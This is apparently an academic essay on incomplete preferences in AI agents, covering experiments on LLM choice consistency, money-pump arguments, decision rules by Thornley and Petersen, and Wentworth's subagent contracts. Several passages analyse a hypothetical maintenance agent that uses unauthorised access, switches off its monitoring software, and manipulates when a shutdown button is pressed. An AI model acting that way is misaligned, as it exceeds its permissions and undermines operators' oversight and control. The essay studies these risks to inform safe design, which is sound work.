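The effect of the current context is the easiest to study. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. It then gave a final answer, usually after seeing advice that supposedly came from another model. When Gemma could see its own first answer, it changed its mind 13.1% of the time, compared with 32.5% when that answer was hidden. With its answer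 visible and no advice, it never changed its mind. Seeing the first answer no longer had this effect when the researchers attributed that answer to another model.

So seeing a record of its own choice can make a model stick to that choice. But the experiment asked about a city's latitude, which has a correct answer, so a model has a reason to repeat its earlier answer if it treats that answer as reliable. An earlier choice of A over B is no evidence that A is better if there was no correct choice between them. To test whether such choices can fill a gap in preferences, the experiment would need to be repeated with options that have passed the sweetening test.

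A system may also take its first valuation of an unfamiliar option from the prompt. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with an index that is 0 if a suggested number has no effect on estimates and 1 if estimates follow it completely. People score about 0.49. The model scored 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented commodities. Bose points out that this may be rational, since the suggested number was the only information the model had. The test involved one model and measured estimates, not preferences. Still, a system that took its first valuation from the prompt and then treated it as a precedent would have the arbitrary but orderly preferences that Ariely and colleagues describe.

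Stored notes affect later choices when they are loaded back into the agent's context. The maintenance agent might write in its log that it chose A over B because a deadline was close. If it rereads the note a week later and treats it as a precedent, the earlier choice binds it, but if it takes the note to apply only to that deadline, the gap remains. Two copies with the same network and different logs could therefore have different preferences. Operators can at least read and delete these notes.

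Earlier choices can also affect later ones through further training, where their influence is harder to see. Suppose the agent's log starts with one choice of A and one of B, and that after each new choice, developers retrain the agent so that its chance of taking A equals the share of A in the log. The early choices then strongly influence the later ones. By the time the log has 100 entries, every total from 1 to 99 choices of A is equally likely, and there is nearly an even chance that one of the options makes up more than three quarters of the log. An agent that tossed a fair coin each time would almost never produce such an uneven split. The retrained agent has only a tendency, since it still sometimes takes the other option, but training that rewarded the more common choice would turn that tendency into a preference.

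Chen and Risen's problem is easier to handle with AI systems, because an experimenter can write the choice into the system's record instead of letting it choose. Half the copies get a history of taking A, and the other half get a history of taking B. Any later difference between the halves must come from the record, because a hidden preference could not have influenced which history a copy received.

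### GPT-4o and the essays about Putin

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on whether choosing changes a language model's attitudes. The experiment copies a classic design from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are thought to feel when their actions conflict with their attitudes. In the human version, people write an essay for a position they oppose. According to the theory, their attitudes then move towards the position they argued for, especially if they believe they chose to write the essay.

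Lehr and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write essays for or against Vladimir Putin, or on an unrelated topic. They then asked it to rate him as a leader, ignoring the essay and relying on its broad knowledge. In half of the main study's 900 runs, they ordered the model to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. The ratings that followed favourable and unfavourable essays differed by 3.2 standard deviations after orders and by 4.2 after "free" choices. Differences in essay quality, as scored by another model, Claude 3.5, did not explain the larger gap.

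So most of the shift appeared without any choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that some of it may be a context effect, in which favourable text makes more favourable text likely. They argue that this can't explain why the illusion of choice makes the shift larger, and suggest that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human self.

Cummins and colleagues reject this in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They found that an essay's slant shifts GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who wrote it, and stress that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can have extreme effects. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answer that they claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient, and that new data invalidate their critics' evidence.

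Whichever side is right about authorship, the comparison with people is in doubt. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the human experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Some wrote arguments for a policy they opposed, such as higher tuition fees, after being reminded that taking part was voluntary, while others were simply told to write them. People who got the reminder felt freer to decline, rating their freedom at 6.5 out of 9 on average, against 4.4 for those who didn't. But their attitudes moved by 1.00 point with the reminder and 0.97 without it, a difference well within chance. Attitudes moved by only 0.47 among people who wrote about something neutral.

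Writing the arguments seems to have changed people's attitudes whether or not they chose to write them, though a stronger sense of freedom might have had an effect. GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice is closer to what the theory predicts about people than to what people did in the largest test of it. The different wording of the two prompts explains this sensitivity at least as well as the idea that GPT-4o has a self.

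The study also provides little evidence about gaps. GPT-4o's training data presumably included a great deal about Putin, and Lehr and colleagues thought one might expect its view of him to be highly stable. They asked for the ratings in the same conversation as the essay, so the results don't show whether the new attitude would last beyond that conversation. To show that a choice fills a gap, an experiment would have to start with options the model doesn't rank, assign the model a record of choosing one, and then offer it a different choice, such as A or N. Running the last step both with and without the record would show where the preference was stored.

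### Whether machines can commit

Several philosophers think that no machine can fill a gap the way a person can. According to Wang, Chang says that current AI designs make no room for hard choices, and proposes that a machine facing one should stop and wait for human input, so that the human can make the commitment.

Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that robots lack normative powers, the authority to create reasons and duties by an act of will, as people do when they promise or sign a contract. A robot may do one thing rather than another, but that doesn't give anyone a reason. They don't think the designers can commit on its behalf either. If designers program it to choose P over R, it never faces a hard choice between them, and it isn't clear that the designers had the standing to settle the matter in advance. Similarly, only the chair can run a meeting, and nobody can make the meeting's decisions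 before it takes place. A user could commit on behalf of a stalled delivery robot by answering its phone call, but then the robot is not fully autonomous.

Wang holds that AI agents can't resolve hard choices, because no known technology lets them change their objectives as people change their desires. Wang calls this the Resolution Problem. On this view, an agent resolves a hard choice by forming a preference it lacked, through deliberation that changes the agent itself. For example, Sartre's student, torn between joining the Free French and caring for his mother, would change himself by deciding to fight. Tossing a coin or switching to a single set of weights would not count as resolving the choice.

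Laitinen and Sahlgren's argument about authority may well be correct, but an agent needs no authority to discard weights. The maintenance agent could do it with a line of code and would then choose A over N from then on, whether or not anybody had a reason to respect its decision. A machine could therefore acquire a lasting preference without acquiring a reason for it.

Wang bases the factual claim on expert opinion and acknowledges that it is hard to prove that something doesn't exist. Some systems already modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but Wang discounts them because humans design the higher-level rules that govern the changes, and do so for human purposes. People didn't design the processes by which they reconsider their own aims either, so the remaining difference is that nobody else designed those processes for a purpose. That difference may matter for autonomy,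 but it is harder to see why it should affect whether deliberation produces a preference.

Suppose the maintenance agent runs on a language model. It reasons at length about A and B, concludes that permissions deserve more weight, records this in its notes, and afterwards consistently takes B over A and N over A. Wang could reply that the model is only playing the part of someone who deliberates, but the agent has still filled the gap on the behavioural definition of preference, and the company's computers will be in the same state either way.

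These arguments are more useful as a warning that, if a machine's pick can become a preference without creating a reason, a company may end up with an agent that reliably uses unauthorised access although nobody decided that it should. That risk supports Chang's proposal that the machine stop and ask. Wang objects that stopping is often impractical, since a self-driving car can't return every hard choice to the driver. Wang also considers letting the agent pick at random or resolve the choice itself. Random picking is quick and easy, but it breaks the link between the agent's internal states and its actions, which makes it harder to hold the agent accountable, if that ever makes sense. If the agent resolves hard choices itself, its objectives change, so it will be harder to interpret and keep aligned.

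A mixture of these approaches seems best for the maintenance agent. It could pick at random when little is at stake, keep no record that it would treat as a precedent, and let an operator make any choice that would change its range of weights. This would at least keep the agent the same as the one its developers tested.

Gaps that developers create on purpose need this protection most. The agents that Thornley and colleagues trained to be neutral between short and long runs had no memory of their earlier runs, but a deployed agent usually keeps some record of its past actions. If it treated one long run as a precedent, it would begin to prefer a late shutdown to an early one.

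## Whether gaps expose an agent to sure losses

An agent that picks at random across its gaps and keeps no record of its picks stays undecided, but it can also end up with a loss. Suppose the maintenance agent has plan A = (10, 4) ready to run. It can run A now, or put it aside and prepare B = (4, 10). If it prepares B, it can then either carry out B or return to the first plan, which the delay has reduced to A− = (9, 4).

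Neither step goes against the agent's preferences. It has a gap between A and B, so it may turn down A. It also has a gap between B and A−, since B scores 8 to A−'s 5.67 at w = 1/3 but 6 to A−'s 7.33 at w = 2/3, so it may then choose A− over B. If it does both, it ends with A− when it could have had A, which it prefers on every acceptable weighting. An agent that tossed a fair coin at each step would do this a quarter of the time.

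This is the basic money pump for incomplete preferences. The loss here comes from the delay, not from an exploiter, but someone could cause the same loss by charging a fee for going back. An agent that was indifferent between A and B would avoid the loss, because it would prefer B to A− at the second step.

### Why nothing compels the loss

The best-known money pumps work on cyclic preferences. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes an academic in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full one. A dean charges $20 for each change of contract. If the academic considers each trade on its own, the dean can sell them three changes, each to a contract they prefer, and leave them with their first contract and $60 less.

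Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. The maintenance agent's pump is non-forcing. The agent could avoid the loss by taking A at the first step or B at the second. An exploiter therefore can't count on a profit, and may end up having only swapped B for A.

A money pump also shows that an agent is irrational only if the agent knows all the coming offers, since losing to someone who knows more isn't irrational. An agent with that knowledge can use backward induction, which means working out what it would choose at the last step and using that prediction to choose at the step before. Backward induction protects even the academic from the dean's original scheme, so Gustafsson has to redesign it to exploit someone who looks ahead. But the maintenance agent can't use backward induction to decide what to do at the first step, because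 it can't predict from its preferences whether it would later pick A− or B.

### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson thinks that gaps are irrational all the same. The argument begins by claiming that a rational agent would run A at once:

1. Putting A aside and then taking A− is an irrational sequence, because the agent knowingly pays for something it could have had for free.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
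3. Taking A− at the second step is not irrational. Only the options still open matter there, and A is a sunk cost.
4. So if the agent goes on to take A−, its mistake was putting A aside.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent in fact does later.
6. So putting A aside is irrational even if the agent goes on to take B.

The resulting precaution principle is that an agent shouldn't pass up an option for a later choice that might leave it with a worse version of that option and can't give it anything it prefers to the original.

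This protects the agent from the basic money pump, but it lets an exploiter build a forcing money pump. The agent holds A and receives up to four offers, one at a time. The offers stop once it accepts one, and it keeps A if it declines all four. Two of the offers are new: A−− = (8, 4) and B− = (3, 10), which is slightly worse than B.

| Offer | What declining can lead to | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
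| 1: A− | A−− or B | accepts |
| 2: A−− | B | either |
| 3: B | A or B− | accepts |
| 4: B− | A | either |

The reasoning in the table starts from the last offer. The agent doesn't rank B− against A, so it might accept or decline the fourth offer. Declining the third offer could therefore lead to B−, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything better than B, so the agent accepts B under the precaution principle. The second offer is then a choice between A−− and B, which the agent also doesn't rank. Declining the first offer could therefore lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, and could not lead to anything better than A−. So the agent accepts A− immediately, though it could have kept A by declining all four offers.

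Gustafsson concludes that the preferences are at fault even in an agent that nobody will ever money-pump, because whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on which offers it happens to receive.

The precaution principle requires more than the agent's own valuations support. Suppose the agent knows that, if it declines B at the third offer, it will take B− with probability p and otherwise keep A. Declining is then worth 6 + 1.67p at w = 1/3 and 8 − 2.67p at w = 2/3, while B is worth 8 and 6. B is better on both weightings only if p is above 0.75. With only a 1% risk of ending with B−, the agent has no preference between accepting B and declining it, but the principle still requires it to accept. That would be sensible if A and B were equally good, since any risk of B− would then make declining worse than accepting, but a small risk doesn't have that effect when there is a gap between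 A and B.

Gustafsson can answer that the six steps assume nothing about probabilities, so a defender of gaps has to reject one of them, most naturally the third.

### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley replies with a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one the agent has already turned down. In the basic pump, an agent that has turned down A will go through with B. In the four-offer pump, an agent that has declined A− won't take A−−, and one that has declined B won't take B−. Declining the first offer can then lead only to A or B. Since A is better than A− and B isn't worse, declining is now the cautious choice.

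Thornley argues that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the coming offers, and it can reason backwards. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and it prefers Y to Z. The policy would make it act against that preference if it ruled out Y for being worse than X but allowed Z. But then, by transitivity, X is better than both Y and Z, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have taken X. The situation therefore never arises, and the same reasoning covers longer menus.

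Gustafsson considers a similar rule, on which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to abandon it. He accepts that the argument for completeness would fail if rationality required following this rule, but he objects that rationality doesn't require it. The agent's only reason for not planning to take B− was that B was available and better. B is no longer available when the fourth offer arrives, so it is hard to see why taking B− then would be irrational.

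Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* addresses this question through a puzzle by Brian Hedden. One box holds tickets for a safari and another holds tickets for a scuba-diving trip. On Monday you put $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday you take one. Your preferences have a gap between the two trips, and adding $50 to either doesn't close it. If you put the money with the safari tickets and then take the scuba box, you lose $50 that you could have kept by putting it with the scuba tickets. You can't rule this out on Monday, because whichever box you put the money in, you could still take the other on Tuesday.

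Seamus Bradley holds that when an agent's preferences don't rank two options, something else can settle which to pick without overriding those preferences. On his view, an earlier pick commits the agent to picking consistently later, much as asserting something commits a speaker to its logical consequences, including ones the speaker hasn't thought of. The agent may have no strong reason to honour the commitment on a particular day, just as someone may have no strong reason to exercise that day, but the general policy is beneficial.

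This may not satisfy someone looking for a requirement of rationality. But it is enough for predicting or designing an AI system, because the system can avoid B− even if taking it isn't irrational. Engineers can build the policy into the system, and following it leaves the agent no worse off by its own preferences.

The policy needs a memory. An agent that has lost its record of turning down A sees only A− and B, and may pick either. Picking at random without keeping a record best prevents picks from becoming preferences, but it also leaves the agent open to the money pump. A compromise is to log the options the agent turns down during a job, without letting it treat any pick as a judgment about how much permissions matter.

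### Missed gains

Bewley's inertia is a simpler safeguard, since an agent that accepts only improvements keeps A in the basic pump. But if the agent can swap A for B and then B for A+ = (11, 4), it refuses the first swap because B is no improvement on A. Looking ahead wouldn't help, because once it held B it would refuse A+ as well. So it keeps A and misses A+, which it prefers to A on every weighting.

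Thornley's policy doesn't guarantee this gain either. At the first step the agent hasn't turned anything down, so the policy permits it to keep A. To rule that out, the agent has to compare whole plans.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a rule for doing so that builds on Richard Bradley's strong maximality. Under strong maximality, the agent eliminates every option that is worse than another, and then any option it considers equal to an eliminated one. The second step makes no difference to the maintenance agent, because its preferences are transitive and so the first step already eliminates any option equal to a worse one. The second step matters for agents that satisfy only Suzumura consistency. Such an agent might prefer A+ to A and be indifferent between A and an exact copy of A, without ranking A+ against the copy. Strong maximality stops it from choosing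 the copy when all three are available.

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this to plans at every step:

- The plan must be strongly maximal among the plans still available.
- If several plans pass, the agent drops any that wasn't acceptable at the outset, as long as one remains that was.

The second condition applies only to plans that pass the first, so the rule never requires the agent to choose against a preference. The table compares the outcomes each rule allows in the basic pump and in the version with a possible gain.

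| Rule | A now, or later A− or B | A now, or later B or A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Pick anything unbeaten at each step | A, A− or B | A, B or A+ |
| Accept only strict improvements | A | A |
| Thornley's policy | A or B | A, B or A+ |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A or B | B or A+ |

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can never compel it to take a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it. When no outcome depends on chance, any Suzumura-consistent agent that uses strong maximality is unexploitable, even if it never looks ahead. Gustafsson's four-offer pump is not a counterexample, because the agent is compelled by the precaution principle rather than by its preferences.

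Opportunism requires the full rule. If the agent knows the whole sequence of choices and at each step adopts a plan that the rule allows, the outcomes it can reach are exactly those that were strongly maximal at the start, so it never ends with an outcome worse than another it could have had.

With chance events, the guarantee is that the agent won't follow a plan if it preferred another in advance, though it can still be unlucky. If the agent picks an acceptable plan afresh at each step, the guarantee holds as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. That restriction isn't needed if the agent uses backward induction, treating each possible pick at a later tie as a separate version of the problem and then comparing the solutions. With strong maximality alone, that procedure doesn't guarantee opportunism.

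The theorems also assume that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout, and Petersen works only with precise probabilities. The maintenance agent qualifies, but Bewley's bettor does not. (Whether an agent that follows such a rule still behaves as if it had gaps is a separate question.)

### A bonus in a closed box

Gaps cause a different difficulty when the agent doesn't know what it is choosing. Caspar Hare discussed the standard case, opaque sweetening, in 2010. In the maintenance version, a fair coin flip determines which of two boxes holds A and which holds B. One of the boxes gets a bonus, which turns A into A+ or B into B+ = (4, 11). The agent has to choose a box without looking inside.

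| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain box | A | B |
| Bonus box | B+ | A+ |

The bonus box seems the obvious choice, since it offers the same chances of better things. The multi-utility theory gives the same result, because the plain box is worth 7 on every weighting and the bonus box is worth 7.5. But if the coin landed heads, the plain box holds A and the bonus box holds B+, and if it landed tails, they hold B and A+. The agent has no preference between the contents in either case. Since it is certain that looking would leave it without a preference, it is unclear why it must have one now.

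The principles of stochastic dominance and statewise maximality conflict here. Stochastic dominance requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, the first gamble is at least as likely to yield something at least as good, and for some outcome more likely. Statewise maximality allows an agent to lack a preference for one gamble over another if, in every state, the agent may lack a preference for the first gamble's outcome over the other's. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue for stochastic dominance and against statewise maximality.

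The argument begins with the idea that an agent may always defer to its better-informed self. But an agent choosing whether to receive a bonus on heads or on tails should be indifferent, even though its better-informed self, which knows how the coin lands, would not be. Perhaps deference is appropriate only for some attitudes, but then a defender of the argument has to explain why lacking a preference is one of them.

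Another defence of statewise maximality is that only final outcomes matter, so a state in which neither outcome is preferred should count for neither gamble. Francis and Gustafsson show that this leads to a cycle of preferences. Suppose there are three equally likely states. The first gamble yields A+, B and A in those states respectively, the second yields A, A+ and B, and the third yields B, A and A+. On this view, the agent should prefer the first gamble to the second, because the first yields A+ where the second yields A in one state, and their outcomes are unranked in the other two. By the same reasoning, it should prefer the second to the third, and the third to the first.

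They propose looking instead at the considerations behind the outcomes, which in the maintenance case are the two scores. The plain box averages 7 on each score and the bonus box averages 7.5, so both considerations favour the bonus box.

Their positive argument doesn't need averages. Say that an agent is coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if it doesn't care which of them comes with heads and which with tails. This is hard to deny when one outcome is better in every respect, since nobody minds which side of a fair coin wins the prize. So let C = (3, 3), which is worse than A and B on both scores. The agent should be coin-flip indifferent between A and C, and between B and C. Now compare four gambles over three equally likely states:

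| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | C |
| G2 | C | B | A |
| G3 | B | C | A |
| G4 | B | A | C |

Each gamble differs from the next only by swapping C with A or B. Under the Sure-Thing Principle, the agent can ignore any state in which two gambles give the same outcome, so it is indifferent between each gamble and the next. By transitivity, it is also indifferent between G1 and G4. Those two differ only by swapping A and B, so the agent is coin-flip indifferent between A and B. It therefore doesn't care whether the plain box holds A on heads and B on tails or the reverse. The bonus box is better than the reversed plain box however the coin lands, so the agent must prefer the bonus box to the plain box.

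Someone who gives up independence, as Lederman does, could resist this, because the Sure-Thing Principle is closely related to independence. Lederman's axiom, Negative Dominance, doesn't forbid preferring the bonus box, since A+ is better than A. But Francis and Gustafsson reject that axiom too. They think Negative Dominance and statewise maximality both make the agent care about overall rankings for their own sake, and not only about the considerations that produce them.

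Repeating the choice also favours the bonus box. Taking the plain box once isn't a sure loss, because what the agent gets is never worse than what it passed up. But suppose the agent faces a hundred such pairs, each with its own coin toss, and the scores add up. If heads comes up between 39 and 61 times, which has a probability of about 98%, always taking the bonus box gives a higher total than always taking the plain box on every acceptable weighting.

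Accepting stochastic dominance doesn't close the gap between A and B. Defenders of gaps do have to give up the idea that a gap between outcomes always carries over to gambles on them. They also have to accept that an agent can prefer the bonus box while knowing that it would lose this preference once the boxes were open. If the agent opened the boxes and then took the plain one however the coin landed, it would be following a plan worth 7 when one worth 7.5 was available, although neither choice would go against its preferences at the time. An agent can rule that plan out by comparing whole plans in advance.

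### Offers the agent did not foresee

Thornley's proof and Petersen's main theorem assume that the agent knows which offers are coming, but a system can't know this if it meets an option it has never represented. The philosopher Martin Peterson objects to planning as a defence because an agent can't have planned for a choice it didn't anticipate. Seamus Bradley doubts that we should demand consistency from an agent in that position, but he designed the commitments in his account to meet the objection anyway. The agent acquires them by making the earlier pick, so they don't depend on a plan.

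Suppose the maintenance agent thinks A and B are its only options, and picks B. While preparing B, it discovers that it could still go back to the first plan, now worth A−. Thornley's policy needs no foresight here because it depends only on what the agent has already turned down. The agent turned down A, which is better than A−, so it stays with B. Inertia gives the same result. Petersen similarly extends Dynamic Strong Maximality so that the agent avoids anything worse than an option it knew it could have had.

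Only part of Thornley's proof depends on foresight. If the policy rules out Y, and the agent prefers Y to Z, then by transitivity the policy rules out Z too, whether or not the agent foresaw the choice. So the policy never makes the agent choose a worse option over a better one. Foresight guarantees that the policy leaves the agent something to choose. Without it, B might turn out to be unavailable, leaving only A− and A−−, both worse than A. The agent then needs a fallback, such as taking the best remaining option. It still ends up with A−, but an agent with complete preferences could have had the same bad luck.

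Unforeseen gains are harder to protect. If the agent runs A and then learns that B would have led to A+, no backward-looking rule can recover the loss. As Petersen points out, complete preferences wouldn't have helped, since an agent that was indifferent between A and B could have made the same choice.

Petersen's original guarantee still holds if the number of choices grows but the possible outcomes stay the same. If new outcomes appear, the extended rule avoids losses for agents with transitive preferences, as long as they can still reach an option that nothing in the enlarged problem beats. These results leave out chance events, though Petersen expects the main conclusions to carry over and leaves that case for later work. So none of them covers an agent that faces both chance events and options it never considered, as deployed systems normally do.

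Gustafsson denies that an agent has a gap just because it hasn't yet compared two options. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank the options if one did compare them, as a calculator can add numbers whose sum it has never stored. On this view, a system that reliably ranks a new option as soon as it meets it had no gap there, so money pumps for incomplete preferences don't apply.

If the system does have a gap, the backward-looking rules protect it only from outcomes that it already ranks as worse. Suppose the maintenance agent has turned down N = (7, 7), and then discovers (7, 7, 1), the same plan with its monitoring software switched off. If switching off the monitor makes the plan worse on all the agent's valuations, the new plan is worse than N, and Thornley's policy rules it out. If it makes the plan worse on some valuations and better on others, the new plan isn't strictly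 worse than N, and the policy allows it. The policy also allows it if the agent has no representation of the monitor and so can't tell the two plans apart. An agent can therefore follow the policy, never take a loss that it could recognise, and still switch off its monitor as the result of a random choice.

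## Whether avoiding losses makes preferences complete

An agent that remembers what it has turned down can avoid sure losses, but its choices then look more settled than its preferences are. Once the maintenance agent has turned down plan A = (10, 4), Thornley's policy makes it choose B = (4, 10) over A− = (9, 4) every time, although it has a preferential gap between the two. An observer who saw only this choice would think the agent prefers B to A−.

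Petersen calls this effect trammelling. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley accepts that agents following such policies act to some extent as if they were resolving their preferential gaps, and that they will behave like agents with complete preferences once they have faced a wide enough variety of choices.

### A restricted choice or a changed preference

The agent might always take B because its record rules out A−, while its acceptable weights still run from 1/3 to 2/3. Or it might have treated its choice of B as narrowing those weights, and discarded every weight above 6/11 (about 0.55), where A− is worth more than B. Later choices can distinguish these cases, and M = (2, 13) is useful for this because it beats B at every weight below 0.6.

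| Later choice | Choice restricted | Preference changed |
|---|---|---|
| B or A−, same job | B | B |
| B or A−, new job where A was never available | either | B |
| B or M, same job | either | M |

If the agent carries its record from job to job, the middle row no longer separates them, but the last one still does.

A permanent record can hide a gap almost completely. Suppose the only options are A, A+ = (11, 4) and B, and the maintenance agent has at some point turned down A+. From then on it always takes B over A and A+ over A, and it may take either of A+ and B. An agent that was indifferent between A+ and B would do the same. To find the gap, an observer has to add a new option, such as B+ = (4, 11). The indifferent agent will always take B+ over A+, but the maintenance agent may take either.

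### The committee and its contract

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them permanently. Wentworth had previously held that a system could refuse to trade between two options in either direction without losing anything, but Nate Soares persuaded him otherwise.

They picture the agent as a committee in which every member has a veto. In their example the members are the authors themselves, who must share a pizza:

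| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David will get three offers to swap their pizza for another, and they accept only if both of them prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

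Before the offers start, they could sign a contract in which each gives up one of those vetoes. Together they would then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. But one of them may give up more than the other. If swaps from anchovy to pepperoni come up far more often than swaps from mushroom to anchovy, David loses a lot of anchovy pizza for little in return. So they let a random draw at signing decide whether each concession takes effect.

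For example, suppose they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the four toppings they don't have. The table gives the chance of ending with each topping, in sixty-fourths.

| Final topping | Both keep their vetoes | Both give one up | John gives his up, David does with probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 19 | 17 |
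| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 |

If both give up a veto for certain, John's expected utility rises by 7/64 and David's by only 1/64. Under the randomised contract, the chance of anchovy stays the same, a 3/64 chance shifts from mushroom to pepperoni, and each gains 3/64 in expected utility. John's concession makes anchovy more likely and David's makes it less likely, so some combination of probabilities leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged.

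David keeps his veto one time in three. When he does, the pair will swap mushroom for anchovy but won't swap between anchovy and pepperoni in either direction. Wentworth and Lorell count this as a complete ranking too, with anchovy and pepperoni tied, because every other topping is either better than both or worse than both.

Their general claim is about strong incompleteness, their name for the ice-cream pattern, in which one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both. Whenever this pattern occurs, a randomised contract can move probability from the worse option to the better one. A utility function already describes any system without the pattern. They conclude that a system with gaps in its preferences is unstable, and that only utility maximisers have no further contract to sign.

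### What the contract requires

The members must have similar beliefs about which offers are coming, or there may be no probabilities that both find attractive. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that members who disagree might bet with each other instead. The contract must also be binding and easy to make, and even rational parties can fail to reach a deal when each has private information.

Every trade in the contract must also have some chance of coming up. A commenter on the post imagines John and David dying on a desert island when a boat arrives that can save only one of them. Neither will agree to be the one who stays, because no later trade can make up for it. Wentworth accepted that the argument may fail when the chance of a needed trade is zero. This exception matters for AI systems because some of the choices that worry developers most, such as seizing control of the operators' computers,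 may be irreversible.

The members are also oddly inconsistent, because they ignore the future when they accept or veto a swap but think about it carefully when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this and offer two ways around it. A far-sighted designer might set the preferences of a short-sighted agent, or the members might value each pizza partly for what they could later swap it for. Those values would change as time ran out or new information arrived, so the contract would have to be an adaptive policy rather than a fixed ranking.

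### The contract in the maintenance case

We can treat the maintenance agent as a committee of two, one member using w = 1/3 and the other w = 2/3. Suppose half its jobs start with A ready and the option to switch to B, and the other half start with B ready and the option to switch to A+.

| Policy | Outcome | Value at w = 1/3 | Value at w = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switch | half A, half B | 7 | 7 |
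| Always switch | half B, half A+ | 7.17 | 7.33 |
| Switch only from A to B | all B | 8 | 6 |
| Switch only from B to A+ | half A, half A+ | 6.17 | 8.33 |

The committee never switches when its members have vetoes, though both would do better if it always did. No single switch is an improvement, because the agent has gaps between A and B and between B and A+. The case therefore has the same form as the bonus in a closed box. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance, as Francis and Gustafsson do, must prefer always switching to never switching, but someone who thinks that a gap in every state can carry over to the gamble may decline the contract at the outset.

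Always switching keeps the share of jobs that use unauthorised access at one half but changes which jobs those are. Wentworth's follow-up post, *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023), identifies the same danger for an AI system with a shutdown button. The system might cause the button to be pressed in some situations and prevent it in others, improving the outcomes while keeping the overall chance of a press the same. The unchanged chance would not reassure its operators, who wanted to decide for themselves when to press the button.

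### Planning in place of a contract

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that the argument considers only one decision rule, the short-sighted veto. An agent could instead follow what Thornley calls the Caprice Rule, ruling out any sequence of trades that is worse than another available sequence and choosing arbitrarily among the rest. In the maintenance case, the rule eliminates the policy of never switching and leaves three others. The agent may adopt any of the three and has no preference among them, so it avoids the bad policy while its preferences remain incomplete.

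Wentworth replied that an agent can think ahead and still not know which trades will come, and that small examples rely on an unstated assumption that most trades will never happen. Thornley answers that the agent can treat an uncertain later trade as part of a lottery and apply the rule to that lottery. If the agent is unaware of the trade, it will miss the gain but won't know that it did, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

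This seems right about the agent's own reasons. It doesn't cover a far-sighted designer's reasons, but Thornley shows that filling the gap in the agent's preferences may not help there either. Suppose a short-sighted agent must choose between A and B. Half the time, choosing B leads to A+, and the other half, choosing A leads to B+. Whether the designer commits the agent to A, commits it to B or lets it toss a coin, the agent misses an improvement half the time. If choosing B instead leads to A+ 60% of the time, committing the agent to B reduces the misses to 40%, but only an agent that looks ahead can avoid them all.

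### When the permitted options shrink

Petersen's answer in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* relies on Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, those they require, and those the agent actually makes (*A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, 2015). For Petersen, trammelling occurs only if earlier choices shrink the set of permitted options. An agent that chooses B has not been trammelled if A was equally permitted.

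| What the agent foresees | Possible outcomes | Trammelling under Petersen's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The coming choices, at least as probabilities | known | none |
| Not all the coming choices | no new ones appear | none |
| Not all the coming choices | new ones appear | possible, but limited |

Petersen proves the results in the last two rows for cases without chance events. The top row rests on a conceptual argument, which *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* illustrates with a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice of direction was arbitrary. Likewise, if the maintenance agent knows from the start that its possible outcomes are A, A− and B, then A− was never acceptable, so refusing it later doesn't remove any permitted option.

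The bottom row covers options that the agent had not considered, for example when it turns down A and only then discovers A−. The agent could not have compared A, B and A− together beforehand, but it must now choose B over A− to avoid a loss. Petersen accepts that this is a form of trammelling.

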